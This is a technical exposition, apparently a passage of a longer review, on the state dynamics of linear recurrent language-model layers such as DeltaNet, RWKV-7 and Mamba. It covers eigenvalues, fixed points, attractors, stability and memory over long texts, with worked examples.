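What the example needs is a way to remove the old value under one key and leave the rest alone. DeltaNet does this with the delta rule, an old learning rule that Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber brought to linear attention in 2021. The layer first reads what the state returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t k_t (v_t − S_(t−1)ᵀ k_t)ᵀ

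The token also sets β_t, a number between 0 and 1 that determines the strength of the edit. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, describe the update as one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½|Sᵀk_t − v_t|². Multiplying out the bracket puts it in the common form:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

If the key k_t has length 1, this transition matrix has one eigenvalue equal to 1 − β_t, and all the others are 1. The matrix multiplies k_t by 1 − β_t and leaves any vector orthogonal to k_t unchanged, because k_tᵀ times that vector is zero. At β_t = 1, the update replaces the component along the key with the new value.

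The three updates treat the example as follows:

| Token | Key | Value | S, plain linear attention | S, decay 0.5 | S, delta rule with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 5 | (2, 5) | (1, 5) | (2, 5) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 4 | (6, 5) | (4.5, 2.5) | (4, 5) |

Only the delta rule ends with the right value under both keys, and it does so because the keys are orthogonal. Suppose instead that the layer stores 2 under (1, 0) and then 10 under the overlapping key (0.8, 0.6). Before the second write, the state returns 1.6 for the new key, so the layer adds 8.4 times that key and ends at (8.72, 5.04). The new key now returns exactly 10, but the old one returns 8.72 instead of 2. At full strength, the delta rule guarantees that the latest pair is correct, but writing that pair can change the values returned for earlier keys that overlap with the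 latest key.

DeltaNet also has no way to clear its state in general, since all eigenvalues but one are 1. Gated DeltaNet therefore adds the decay of Mamba-2:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

One of its eigenvalues is α_t (1 − β_t), and the rest are α_t. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a later variant, gives every key entry its own decay. In these versions, β_t controls both erasing and writing. Hatamizadeh and colleagues propose Gated DeltaNet-2, which also separates the two, using one vector of gates to select the key entries used for erasing and another to select the value entries to write. They report that it had the best overall results in their own comparison with Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Mamba-3 variants at 1.3 billion parameters.

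Replacing β_t with 2β_t in the delta rule's transition matrix allows negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalue along the key becomes 1 − 2β_t, which ranges from 1 to −1. At −1, the update reverses the sign of the old content stored under the key without changing its magnitude. Some simple counting tasks, such as telling odd from even, require sign flips or rotations.

### RWKV from version 4 to version 7

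The RWKV models went through a similar series of changes, which Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, set side by side. RWKV-4 keeps a vector instead of a matrix, plus a second vector that serves as normaliser. Each entry fades at a rate fixed in training. RWKV-5 has a matrix state without the normaliser, still with fixed decay rates. In RWKV-6 the token sets the decay of each key entry, so the transition matrix is diag(w_t), a diagonal matrix with the decays w_t as its entries. RWKV-7 adds an extended delta rule:

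S_t = (diag(w_t) − (a_t ⊙ κ_t) κ_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

The removal key κ_t, which has length 1, determines where the layer erases. It can differ from the key k_t used for writing, so the layer can delete one association while storing another. The vector a_t replaces β_t and gives each key entry its own erasure strength.

Peng and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of this transition matrix are real, lie between −1 and 1, and include at most one negative number. In the released models, all decays in w_t are above 0.545, which raises the proof's lower bound on the eigenvalues to −0.455. A component therefore always loses more than half its size when it changes sign. They restricted the range because training had been unstable.

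The state can grow without bound even if the eigenvalues at every token are between −1 and 1, because the matrices change from token to token and a product of matrices can grow even when each factor has small eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) and its transpose both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, but their product has an eigenvalue of about 4.5. Mamba, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet avoid this problem because their transition matrices never lengthen a vector. For RWKV-7, Peng and colleagues prove stability only if a_t is the same at every token. The models do vary a_t, but Peng and colleagues report no trouble in practice. They also report that entries in the state of RWKV-6 could grow into the thousands, while those of RWKV-7 generally stay stable.

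### Mamba-3 and rotation

S4 had complex eigenvalues, and Mamba dropped them to keep the computation simple. Mamba-3 brings them back in a form that depends on the token. If a component of A has the complex value a + iθ, one step multiplies the state by

e^(Δ(a + iθ)) = e^(Δa) (cos Δθ + i sin Δθ)

which shrinks it by e^(Δa) and turns it through the angle Δθ. In real numbers, this amounts to taking the state's rows in pairs and rotating each pair. The transition matrix becomes α_t R_t, where R_t consists of 2 × 2 rotation blocks whose angles the layer computes from the token. A rotation by 180 degrees flips both rows of a pair.

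The layer can keep a running total of the rotation angles and rotate each key and query by the current total, instead of rotating the large state matrix. If the total was 30 degrees when a key arrived and is 100 degrees when a query arrives, their dot product depends on the 70-degree difference, as it would if the state had been rotated. The state then follows a Mamba-2 recurrence with scalar decay. Many transformers use a similar technique, rotary position embeddings, but their angles depend only on a token's position, while the angles in Mamba-3 also depend on what the tokens are.

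Mamba-3 also changes the write, which now combines the current token's contribution with some of the previous token's. This comes from a trapezoidal approximation of the input integral. On its own, the change lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only slightly, from 15.81 to 15.72 in a model with 440 million parameters.

### Eigenvalues and state sizes compared

The table lists what a single token can do to the old content. Exponential decays can approach "hold" (a decay of 1) and "overwrite" (a decay of 0) but never reach them. The sizes for Mamba-2, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet are from the language models that Lahoti and colleagues trained for comparison.

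| Layer | Transition matrix | Eigenvalues | Effect of one token on old content | State per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | Constant | Complex, the same for every token | Fade, rotate | One vector per channel |
| Mamba | exp(Δ_t A), diagonal | 0 to 1, set entry by entry | Hold, fade, overwrite | One vector per channel |
| Mamba-2 | α_t I | α_t for all, 0 to 1 | Hold, fade or overwrite the whole head | 128 × 64 = 8,192 |
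| DeltaNet | I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ | 1 − β_t once, otherwise 1 | Hold, overwrite under one key | Key length × value length |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | α_t (1 − β_t) once, otherwise α_t | Hold, fade, overwrite under one key | 128 × 256 = 32,768 |
| Gated DeltaNet with 2β_t | α_t (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | α_t (1 − 2β_t) once, otherwise α_t | The same, and flip under one key | 96 × 192 = 18,432 (Olmo Hybrid) |
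| RWKV-7 | diag(w_t) − (a_t ⊙ κ_t) κ_tᵀ | Above −0.455 and below 1, at most one negative | Hold, fade, overwrite under one key, weak flip | 64 × 64 = 4,096 |
| Mamba-3 | α_t R_t | Complex pairs of size α_t | Hold, fade, overwrite, rotate | 128 × 64 = 8,192 |

Comparing state sizes per head can be misleading because models have different numbers of heads. The Mamba-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters works out to 64 heads, which gives a state of about 524,000 numbers per layer.

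State size limits how much a layer can recall. Peng and colleagues tested two-layer RWKV-7 models on texts of 2,048 tokens containing 256 key-value pairs, and a model with a state of 8,192 numbers recalled 73 per cent of the pairs. Doubling the state size raised recall to 95 per cent, and doubling it again raised it to 99 per cent. The update rule also matters. Lahoti and colleagues found that a Mamba-3 variant that writes four key-value pairs per token matched Mamba-2's perplexity while using a state half the size.

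### The rest of the block

Before updating the state matrix S, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet use a short convolution to blend each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. RWKV uses a simpler version called token shift, which mixes in only the previous token. These models therefore have to store the recent vectors along with S while generating text. Mamba-3 omits the convolution. With its new write rule and added bias terms, its perplexity was 15.72 without a convolution and 15.85 with one.

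After the readout, an output gate multiplies the result entry by entry with numbers computed from the current token. Normalisation rescales vectors to a standard size, and models apply it in different places. RWKV-7 normalises what each head reads from its state, so halving a head's entire state would leave that part of the output unchanged. In such a layer, uniform decay has an effect only by weakening old content relative to new writes.

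The gates, decays and step sizes are nonlinear functions of the token, often sigmoids or exponentials. None of them depends on the layer's own previous state, unlike the gates of an LSTM. For a given sequence of inputs, the state is therefore

S_t = (A_t ⋯ A_1) S_0 + (terms that do not contain S_0)

which is exactly linear in the starting state S_0, apart from the added terms. This holds for one layer at a time. The second layer receives the output of the first, which has passed through a gate, a normalisation and usually a feed-forward network. A change in the first layer's state therefore alters the transition matrices of the second, and the model as a whole is nonlinear in its combined state.

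### Which released models use these layers

Large models that use recurrent layers mostly combine them with softmax attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI, which repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Each recurrent layer has 30 heads and a state of about 553,000 numbers, which take up 1.05 mebibytes. In the paper's comparison, a full attention layer with 32 heads needs 512 mebibytes for its cache at 32,000 tokens. Olmo Hybrid also matched the earlier Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after 49 per cent fewer training tokens, although the two training runs differed in some details besides the architecture.

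Merrill and colleagues also list Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 among the recent hybrids, some of them trained on as many as 36 trillion tokens. The smallest Qwen3.5 model has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers, the same three-to-one ratio (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026, *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*). Falcon-H1 instead puts Mamba-2 and attention side by side in every block. Purely recurrent models are smaller. The largest RWKV-7 model in the 2025 release has 2.9 billion parameters. Lahoti and colleagues tested Mamba-3 at up to 1.5 billion parameters, and they expect linear layers to appear mainly in hybrids.

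Olmo Hybrid uses the doubled β_t. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 do not use it, so a single token in their recurrent layers can weaken or overwrite old content but cannot flip or rotate it.

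## Fixed points and attractors when the update is linear in the state

When the same token arrives over and over, a recurrent layer applies the same transition matrix and the same write each time. Its update becomes

h_t = A h_(t−1) + b

with constant A and b. A matrix state fits this form too, because each column of S follows an equation of this kind with the same A. A fixed point is a state h* with h* = A h* + b, or equivalently

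(I − A) h* = b

When the update is linear in the state, we can find the fixed points by solving a system of linear equations, whereas an LSTM requires a numerical search from many starting states. Most of the results below follow algebraically from the update rules, so they hold for any trained weights. They apply directly to a model's first layer, whose input depends only on the current token and, through the short convolution, the few tokens before it. Higher layers need a further argument because their input also depends on the states of the layers below.

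### One fixed point, none, or a whole plane

If 1 is not an eigenvalue of A, the matrix I − A has an inverse and there is exactly one fixed point:

h* = (I − A)^(−1) b

If 1 is an eigenvalue of A, the fixed-point equation has either no solution or a whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set of them. It never has several isolated solutions, because if g and h are fixed points, so is every point on the line through them. For example, the update maps their midpoint to the average of Ag + b and Ah + b, which is the midpoint again since Ag + b = g and Ah + b = h. The same calculation works for the other points on the line.

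Subtracting the fixed-point equation from the update gives

h_t − h* = A (h_(t−1) − h*)

The linear description of the dynamics is exact at any distance from the fixed point, whereas for an LSTM it was an approximation that held only nearby. If all eigenvalues of A lie inside the unit circle, every starting state converges to h*. The fixed point (I − A)^(−1) b then also equals b + Ab + A²b + …, which is the latest write plus the decayed contributions of all earlier ones.

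A single layer of this type therefore cannot reproduce the memory that Sussillo and Barak found in their network with three input lines, where eight attractors stored the eight combinations of signs. It could store three numbers along directions with eigenvalue 1, but this memory would be more fragile because errors along those directions never fade.

### What each layer does with a repeated token

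The sentiment studies held the input at zero. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives Mamba's step size as Δ = ln(1 + e^(w · x)), where w is a trained vector. With x = 0, the step size is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the layer adds nothing to the state. A state entry with a = −1 halves at every token, and the whole state decays to the origin. Bias terms change the decay rate, and a bias that adds a small constant to the state at each token moves the fixed point away from the origin.

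No actual token is a zero vector, so it is more informative to repeat a real one. Each entry of Mamba's state then settles at

h* = Δ B x / (1 − e^(Δa))

If a = −1 and Bx = 1, raising Δ from 0.1 to 2 moves the resting point from 1.05 to 2.31 and shortens the time constant from 10 tokens to half a token. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) instead describes Mamba with an exact integral of the input. In that form, the resting point is Bx/|a| for any step size, and Δ affects only how quickly the state reaches it.

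For Mamba-2, the fixed point is S* = k vᵀ / (1 − α). With α = 0.9, the state converges to ten times a single write, and whatever it held before decays to zero.

Plain linear attention has A = I. If a token writes nothing, every state is a fixed point. If the token does write something, there is no fixed point at all, because each repetition adds the same matrix to S. The normalised output still settles. Suppose the layer has read the first two tokens of the earlier three-token example, so that S = (2, 5) and z = (1, 1), and then reads the third token, with key (1, 0) and value 4, n times. The query (1, 0) now returns

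(2 + 4n) / (1 + n)

which is 3 after one repetition, 3.82 after ten and 3.98 after a hundred. The output approaches 4, but slowly, with a gap proportional to 1/(n + 1). A fixed-point search on the state would find nothing here.

The normaliser also complicates the zero-input case. The feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues turns a zero key into a vector of ones, so z keeps growing while S stays the same, and the output shrinks without any loss of stored information.

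In DeltaNet, a repeated token with β above zero leaves the state unchanged exactly when kᵀS = vᵀ, meaning the state already returns v for the key k. This sets one condition per value entry and leaves all other directions free. With S = (2, 5), the key (1, 0), the value 4 and β = 0.5, repeated updates move the first number from 2 to 3, 3.5 and 3.75, while the second stays at 5. Every state of the form (4, s) is a fixed point. These states form an exact line attractor, with an eigenvalue of 1 along the line, whereas the line attractors in the sentiment networks were only approximate. Each key-value pair has its own line attractor.

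Gated DeltaNet's decay removes the free directions, because values stored under keys orthogonal to the repeated key fade, with a time constant of 100 tokens for α = 0.99. At the fixed point, reading the state with the repeated key gives βv / (1 − α(1 − β)), which is 0.99v for the same α and β = 0.5.

| Layer | If a token writes nothing | If one token repeats | Fixed points for the repeated token |
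|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | S stays as it is | S grows, normalised output approaches v | None |
| Mamba, Mamba-2 | Decays to zero | Settles | One |
| Mamba-3 | Decays to zero, possibly in a spiral | Settles, possibly in a spiral | One |
| DeltaNet | S stays as it is | Value under k approaches v, the rest stays | A flat set, all S with kᵀS = vᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | Decays to zero | Value under k settles near v, the rest fades | One |

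### Two tokens and the cycle between them

Real text rarely repeats one token for long. To see what happens when tokens vary, take a layer whose state is a single number and a vocabulary of two tokens:

Token A: h_t = 0.9 h_(t−1) + 1

Token B: h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) − 1

The fixed point is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for token A and −1/(1 − 0.5) = −2 for token B. Each A moves the state a tenth of the way towards 10, and each B moves it halfway towards −2. The table shows the states of two copies of the layer, one starting at each fixed point, as both process the sequence B A B A and so on.

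| Tokens read | Latest token | Copy started at 10 | Copy started at −2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 1 | B | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | A | 4.6 | −0.8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | B | 1.3 | −1.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | A | 2.17 | −0.26 | 2.43 |
| 8 | A | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 16 | A | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Both copies approach the same cycle, with h ≈ 0.18 after each A and h ≈ −0.91 after each B, and the cycle visits neither fixed point. In the cycle, applying B's rule and then A's returns the value after A to itself, so h = 0.9(0.5h − 1) + 1, which gives h = 0.1/0.55. Applying B's rule to this value gives −0.91.

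Repeating A A B makes the state cycle through 0.92, 1.83 and −0.08. If a coin toss decides each token, the state never settles. Its long-run average is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1.5. Reaching 9 from 0 would take 22 A's in a row. With texts like these, the state is usually not near either fixed point.

The last column of the table is more useful. The writes +1 and −1 cancel when we subtract one copy from the other, so the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each A and 0.5 at each B, wherever the two copies are. For any given text there is one trajectory that all starting states approach, and this trajectory takes over the role of the attractor. For a general layer, once the starting state has faded, it is

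h_t = b_t + A_t b_(t−1) + A_t A_(t−1) b_(t−2) + …

With a constant token, the products of transition matrices in this sum become powers of one matrix.

Researchers who study input-driven networks call this convergence the echo state property. Ashwin and Ceni (2023), in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, use a more general measure, the echo index, which counts how many stable responses a network has to the same input. An index of 1 is the echo state property. Their systems switch among a finite set of maps, much as a language model's first layer does from token to token, but each of their maps can have several attractors. The index depends heavily on how many times each map repeats before the next switch. Under weak input the index equals the number of attractors the network has without input, and under strong input it falls to 1. A single layer with a linear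 update can't have an index above 1, because if one response attracts nearby states, differences between runs must shrink, and by linearity they shrink however large they start.

Zero-input fixed points were informative in the sentiment networks because neutral words barely changed the state, so their effect was close to that of zero input. Selective layers have no comparable neutral input, because each token also sets its own transition matrix.

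### Stacked layers and generated text

Under constant input, stacking these layers does not create multiple attractors, provided that each layer contracts. This holds even though the stack as a whole is nonlinear and nonlinear networks can have several attractors.

When one token repeats, the first layer converges to its only fixed point, so its output converges to a constant vector. The operations between layers are continuous, so the second layer's input also converges, as do its transition matrix and write. The second layer then converges to the fixed point determined by those limits. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the whole stack converges to the same state from any initial state.

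This depends on information flowing only upwards. At any token, the second layer's state has no effect on the first layer's next state. All the entries for such downward effects in the Jacobian of the combined state are therefore zero, so the eigenvalues of the stack are those of its layers taken together. A classical RNN with feedback among its neurons has no such restriction. The argument does not cover DeltaNet layers without decay, which do not contract, or the softmax layers of a hybrid model, which keep a growing cache.

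A similar argument applies to changing text. If two copies of the model start in different states and read the same text, the states of their first layers converge. The second layers then receive nearly the same input, so their states converge too. This requires that the contraction not become arbitrarily weak as the copies read. A small difference in a low layer could still cause a large temporary difference in a higher one.

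This stacking argument is an inference from the architecture, not a published theorem about trained models. In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025) prove that if a single selective layer loses a minimum share of a suitably defined energy at all times, its starting state fades exponentially for every admissible sequence of tokens. They warn that their stability test for Mamba's recurrence does not certify the stability of a full deep network.

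The guarantee no longer holds once the model generates text, because each output then becomes the next input. Suppose the two-token layer always generates A when h is above zero and B otherwise. From h = 0.1 it generates A, which moves h to 1.09, and it keeps generating A as h approaches 10. From h = −0.1 it keeps generating B as h approaches −2. Both fixed points are now attractors, and each corresponds to a model that keeps repeating one token. The distance between the two states grows from 0.2 towards 12, even though both updates contract, because the generated token switches between A and B at h = 0.

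Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop of this kind in transformers. In each round, the model reads a fixed prompt followed by one vector, then replaces that vector with the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their next-token probabilities. Jones varied the sampling temperature and the strength of a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the residual stream. Depending on these settings, the loop settled into repeating text or behaved chaotically. For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 30 per cent of the settings in the most finely mapped region met a test for chaos over a limited number of steps. At another setting, a computer-assisted proof shows that attracting cycles of two and three steps coexist.

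The derivative of this loop is the product of the network's Jacobian and 1/T times the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities. The second factor is large when the leading tokens are nearly tied. In the Qwen model, most of the extra growth that steering caused came from this factor, much as in the two-token layer. Jones's loop differs from ordinary generation, in which the context grows and the model samples one token at a time. It is also not direct evidence about recurrent layers, but it shows that feedback through the output of a real language model can produce several attractors and chaos.

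Farid notes that in a transformer, whose context keeps growing, a repetition loop is an attractor only with respect to the most recent tokens. A purely recurrent model has a state of fixed size, so if it always generates the most likely token, a repetition loop can be an attractor of the full state.

### Attractors over depth in Mamba

Two papers on recurrent language-model layers report fixed points or attractors unrelated to memory over tokens. Nguyen and colleagues treat depth in a Mamba model as time and track how each token's vector changes from layer to layer. Under simplifying assumptions, including the same parameters at every layer, they prove that for almost all starting points every token's vector converges to the first token's vector or its negative. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, concentration on the first token increased with depth and dominated in the later layers.

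This result is compatible with the decay of old tokens because it concerns one text passing through more and more layers, while the decay concerns a fixed layer reading more and more text. In Nguyen and colleagues' equations, the first token's pull on a later one weakens with every token in between but never reaches zero. The first token itself stays still, because no earlier token pulls on it. Given unlimited depth, even a weak pull is therefore enough to bring the later token to it.

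*Fixed-Point RNNs* (Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed points over depth as a design tool. Training is fast when transition matrices are diagonal, but dense matrices, which mix all entries of the state, are more expressive. The method applies a diagonal recurrence repeatedly to the same text, with a mixing step in between, until the result stops changing. The result is then the sequence of hidden states of a dense recurrence, and these states still change from token to token.

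### Transition matrices that do not commute

In the two-token layer, the eigenvalues of the individual steps were enough to predict how fast differences shrink over a text, because the order in which numbers are multiplied doesn't change their product. The same is true of diagonal matrices. *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models* (2024) notes that this also holds for all matrices that commute (AB = BA), since a single change of coordinates makes them all diagonal. The update matrices of Mamba and Mamba-2 commute. Those of Mamba-3 do too, because rotations within the same plane commute.

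The transition matrices of DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 generally do not commute, so estimating the memory of the whole sequence from eigenvalues at single tokens can give too high or too low a result. The pair of matrices in the discussion of RWKV-7 can lead to an underestimate, because the state decays if either matrix repeats but can grow if the two alternate.

DeltaNet shows the opposite error. Tokens that would each preserve part of the old state forever on their own can erase all of it when they alternate. Suppose one token writes 4 under the key (1, 0) and another writes 10 under the overlapping key (0.8, 0.6), both with β = 1. Each transition matrix then has an eigenvalue of 1. If the tokens alternate from S = (2, 5), the first changes S to (4, 5), the second changes it to (7.04, 7.28), and the first then changes it to (4, 7.28). The next time the first token returns, S becomes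 (4, 8.74), and over further repetitions it converges to (4, 11.33). This state returns the correct value for both keys, so neither token changes it. Each token has a line of fixed points, and this common fixed point exists because the two lines cross. The eigenvalues of the two-token product are 0.64 and 0, so the influence of the starting state decays to zero.

Even for a constant matrix, eigenvalues describe only the long-run behavior of the state. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) constructs an SSM whose transition matrix has only zero eigenvalues. Such a matrix can shift each entry of the state to the next position at every step and drop it only at the end. The model can therefore remember a fixed number of recent tokens perfectly, although the zero eigenvalues might suggest that it forgets everything at once.

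Control theorists use the joint spectral radius to bound growth over all possible texts. *Converse Lyapunov theorems for discrete-time linear switching systems with regular switching sequences* (Philippe and Jungers, 2014) defines it as the limit, as t grows, of the t-th root of the greatest factor by which any product of t transition matrices can lengthen a vector. If it is below 1, all differences between states shrink to zero whatever the text. Otherwise, for some sequence of tokens, they do not. For the growing pair from the RWKV-7 example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) and its transpose, the joint spectral radius is about 2.12, the square root of the 4.5-fold growth from applying each matrix once.

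If the joint spectral radius is below 1, the layer can also be treated as a contraction. There is then a norm in which every token shrinks the difference between two states, even if the Euclidean norm of that difference sometimes increases (Berger, 2025, *On the differentiability of the value function of switched linear systems*).

For DeltaNet with β between 0 and 1, the joint spectral radius is exactly 1, because no token's transition matrix lengthens a vector, and repeating a token leaves every vector orthogonal to its key unchanged. For Gated DeltaNet, the joint spectral radius is at most the largest decay factor α that any token can produce. For RWKV-7 with varying a_t, the eigenvalues of the transition matrices do not give a general bound.

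The joint spectral radius allows any token to follow any other, but language is more restricted. Philippe and Jungers use a constrained version that includes only sequences a finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states) can produce. Suppose each matrix in the growing pair had to repeat at least ten times before the other could follow. Ten repetitions shrink any vector to at most 4 per cent of its original length, so the state would always decay.

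These quantities are hard to compute for a language model. The basic approximation of Philippe and Jungers can overestimate the constrained radius by a factor of up to √n for a state with n entries, which is 11.3 for n = 128. Working with blocks of ten tokens reduces this factor to about 1.3, but the number of possible blocks grows exponentially with their length. In higher layers, the transitions depend on the whole context, so the method has no finite list of matrices to start from.

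### Mamba's Lyapunov exponent

The joint spectral radius describes the worst text. A maximal Lyapunov exponent describes one particular text, as the average rate at which nearby states separate. For a recurrence with transition matrices A_t it is

λ_max = lim (1/T) ln ‖A_T ⋯ A_1‖

as T goes to infinity, where ‖·‖ is the greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. In the two-token layer with coin tosses it is (ln 0.9 + ln 0.5)/2, or −0.40, which corresponds to a time constant of 2.5 tokens. The worst text, all A's, gives −0.105 and 9.5 tokens.

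Halloran and colleagues prove that the maximal Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba or Mamba-2 recurrence is never positive. The proof is short. Since the transition matrices are diagonal exponentials, their product is the exponential of a sum. For the entry of the state that decays most slowly, with constant a_i, the exponent is therefore

λ_max = a_i × (average step size)

The implementation keeps a_i at or below zero, and step sizes are never negative, so their product is never positive. Nearby states therefore cannot separate exponentially, which rules out chaos within the recurrence.

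The theorem was meant to settle the worry that rounding errors might grow from token to token, which had led developers to advise training Mamba in full 32-bit precision. Halloran and colleagues ran models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 and measured how far their accuracy on MMLU moved from the 32-bit result. They compared Mamba with transformers, in particular Pythia, which was trained on the same text. They then repeated the comparison after fine-tuning smaller models. The table gives the average absolute change in percentage points.

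| Models | Format | Mamba | Pythia | OpenELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | FP16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | – |
| As released | BF16 | 0.48 | 0.41 | – |
| Fine-tuned | FP16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | BF16 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Mamba tolerated low precision about as well as the transformers before fine-tuning and somewhat better afterwards. This answers the practical question fairly well for models of this size, but it is only weak support for the theorem. The experiments measured test scores, not the separation of hidden states, and the transformers did similarly well without a recurrence over tokens, so a stable recurrence can't explain their results. Fine-tuning also updated all the weights of the 32-bit models but trained small added matrices in the 16-bit models, so that comparison changed the training method as well as the precision.

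Rounding also differs from the theorem's setting because a 16-bit model adds a new error at every token, while the theorem follows one small change to the state and input through the rest of the text. If the state keeps a share λ of its content per token, the total from errors of size ε stays bounded but can grow to ε/(1 − λ), which is 1,000 times a single error for λ = 0.999.

Halloran and colleagues' theorem concerns the recurrence within one block. It extends to a stack of Mamba layers reading a given text, because the state of an upper layer does not influence the state of a lower one. It does not extend to generation, as the two-token example showed. A stable state also does not guarantee reliable outputs. Zubić and Scaramuzza added a penalty for unstable behaviour when they trained a Mamba-based model to forecast time series. Violations of their stability condition fell by about 92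 per cent and forecasts on clean data stayed almost as accurate, but forecasts from corrupted inputs did not improve.

Nearby trajectories need not converge when the exponent is zero, although Halloran and colleagues also state that they converge whenever it is zero or negative. In plain linear attention the exponent is exactly 0, and two states that start apart stay the same distance apart. Decay factors below 1 do not guarantee convergence either. *SEMA* (2025) infers from Mamba's factors lying between 0 and 1 that their product goes to zero, but the product of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on approaches 1/2. A layer with these factors would have an exponent of 0 and keep half of its starting state indefinitely.

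This case does not arise in a trained Mamba layer. Normalisation bounds the layer's inputs, so its step size has a positive minimum and its exponent is strictly negative. But that minimum can be very small, so the exponent can be close to zero. An exponent of −0.00001 gives a time constant of 100,000 tokens, and over a text of 2,000 tokens the state would lose only about 2 per cent of what it held along that direction.

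## Slow directions, forgetting and failure on long texts

In the sentiment networks, information lay along a curve of slow points that had to be found by numerical search. In a layer whose update is linear in the state, the slow directions under constant input are the eigenvectors of the transition matrix with eigenvalues close to 1. They span a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, so the slow manifold is never curved. In Mamba, each slow direction is a single entry of the state, while in Mamba-2, all entries in a head decay at the same rate.

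How close to 1 is close enough depends on the length of the text. The table sets the time constant, −1/ln λ, beside the share of old content that remains after texts of three lengths:

| λ | Time constant (tokens) | Kept after 100 tokens | Kept after 2,000 | Kept after 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.003% | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 37% | almost nothing | almost nothing |
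| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 90% | 14% | almost nothing |
| 0.9999 | about 10,000 | 99% | 82% | 4% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on texts of 2,000 tokens does little to favor an eigenvalue of 0.99999 over an eigenvalue of 1, but the two behave very differently on much longer texts.

### Integrators

If an eigenvalue is exactly 1, the state along its direction follows

h_t = h_(t−1) + b_t

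and adds up everything written to it. Engineers call this an integrator, and it is the linear counterpart of a line attractor. When nothing is written, every value of h is a fixed point. If positive words write +1, negative words −1 and neutral words 0, the integrator keeps the same tally as the sentiment networks.

An integrator needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Over 10,000 tokens, an eigenvalue of 0.999 reduces the first write to less than a hundredth of a per cent of its original size, while 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. The writes need tuning too, since an unwanted bias of 0.01 per token adds up to 100 over the same text, which is larger than a count of a few dozen words. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet have an eigenvalue of 1 by construction, and Mamba's exponential keeps the eigenvalue from exceeding 1, but none of these designs removes a bias in the writes.

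A nonlinear network can also limit such errors by saturating, which a linear update cannot do. In *M²RNN* (2026), a GRU trained to track a permutation over sequences of 128 tokens stayed at least 99.5 per cent accurate at 512 tokens, while the best network with a linear update failed beyond 256. The comparison does not show that saturation caused the difference.

With an eigenvalue slightly below 1, the integrator leaks. If the writes average μ, the average state after t tokens is

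μ (1 − λ^t) / (1 − λ)

which levels off only after several time constants. With a time constant of 10,000 tokens, the average has reached 19 per cent of its final value after 2,048 tokens and 56 per cent after 8,192. A slow direction can therefore still be filling up when a training text ends, and on a longer text it takes values that the model has never had to read.

### Gates that open and close a memory

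How slowly a direction in Mamba's state decays depends on the text as well as the weights. Over a stretch of text, an entry of the state keeps a fraction exp(a × sum of step sizes) of its old content, so a direction can be slow at most tokens and still lose almost all its content at one. With a = −1 and the step sizes of the earlier comma and paragraph break, consider a stretch with 99 tokens at 0.001 and one at 5. The time constant is 1,000 tokens at each of the 99, but only 0.6 per cent of the old content remains at the end of the stretch. The average step size gives an effective time constant of about 20 tokens.

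Since the step size also controls writing, a layer that has to store a phone number needs large steps at the digits and very small ones afterwards. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested whether trained models do this. They gave two Mamba-2 models, with 8 billion and 7.3 billion parameters, a name followed by a phone book, and asked for that person's number at the end. Because the name came first, the models needed to keep only ten digits, which their states could easily hold. The models still often failed when the phone book was long. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy.

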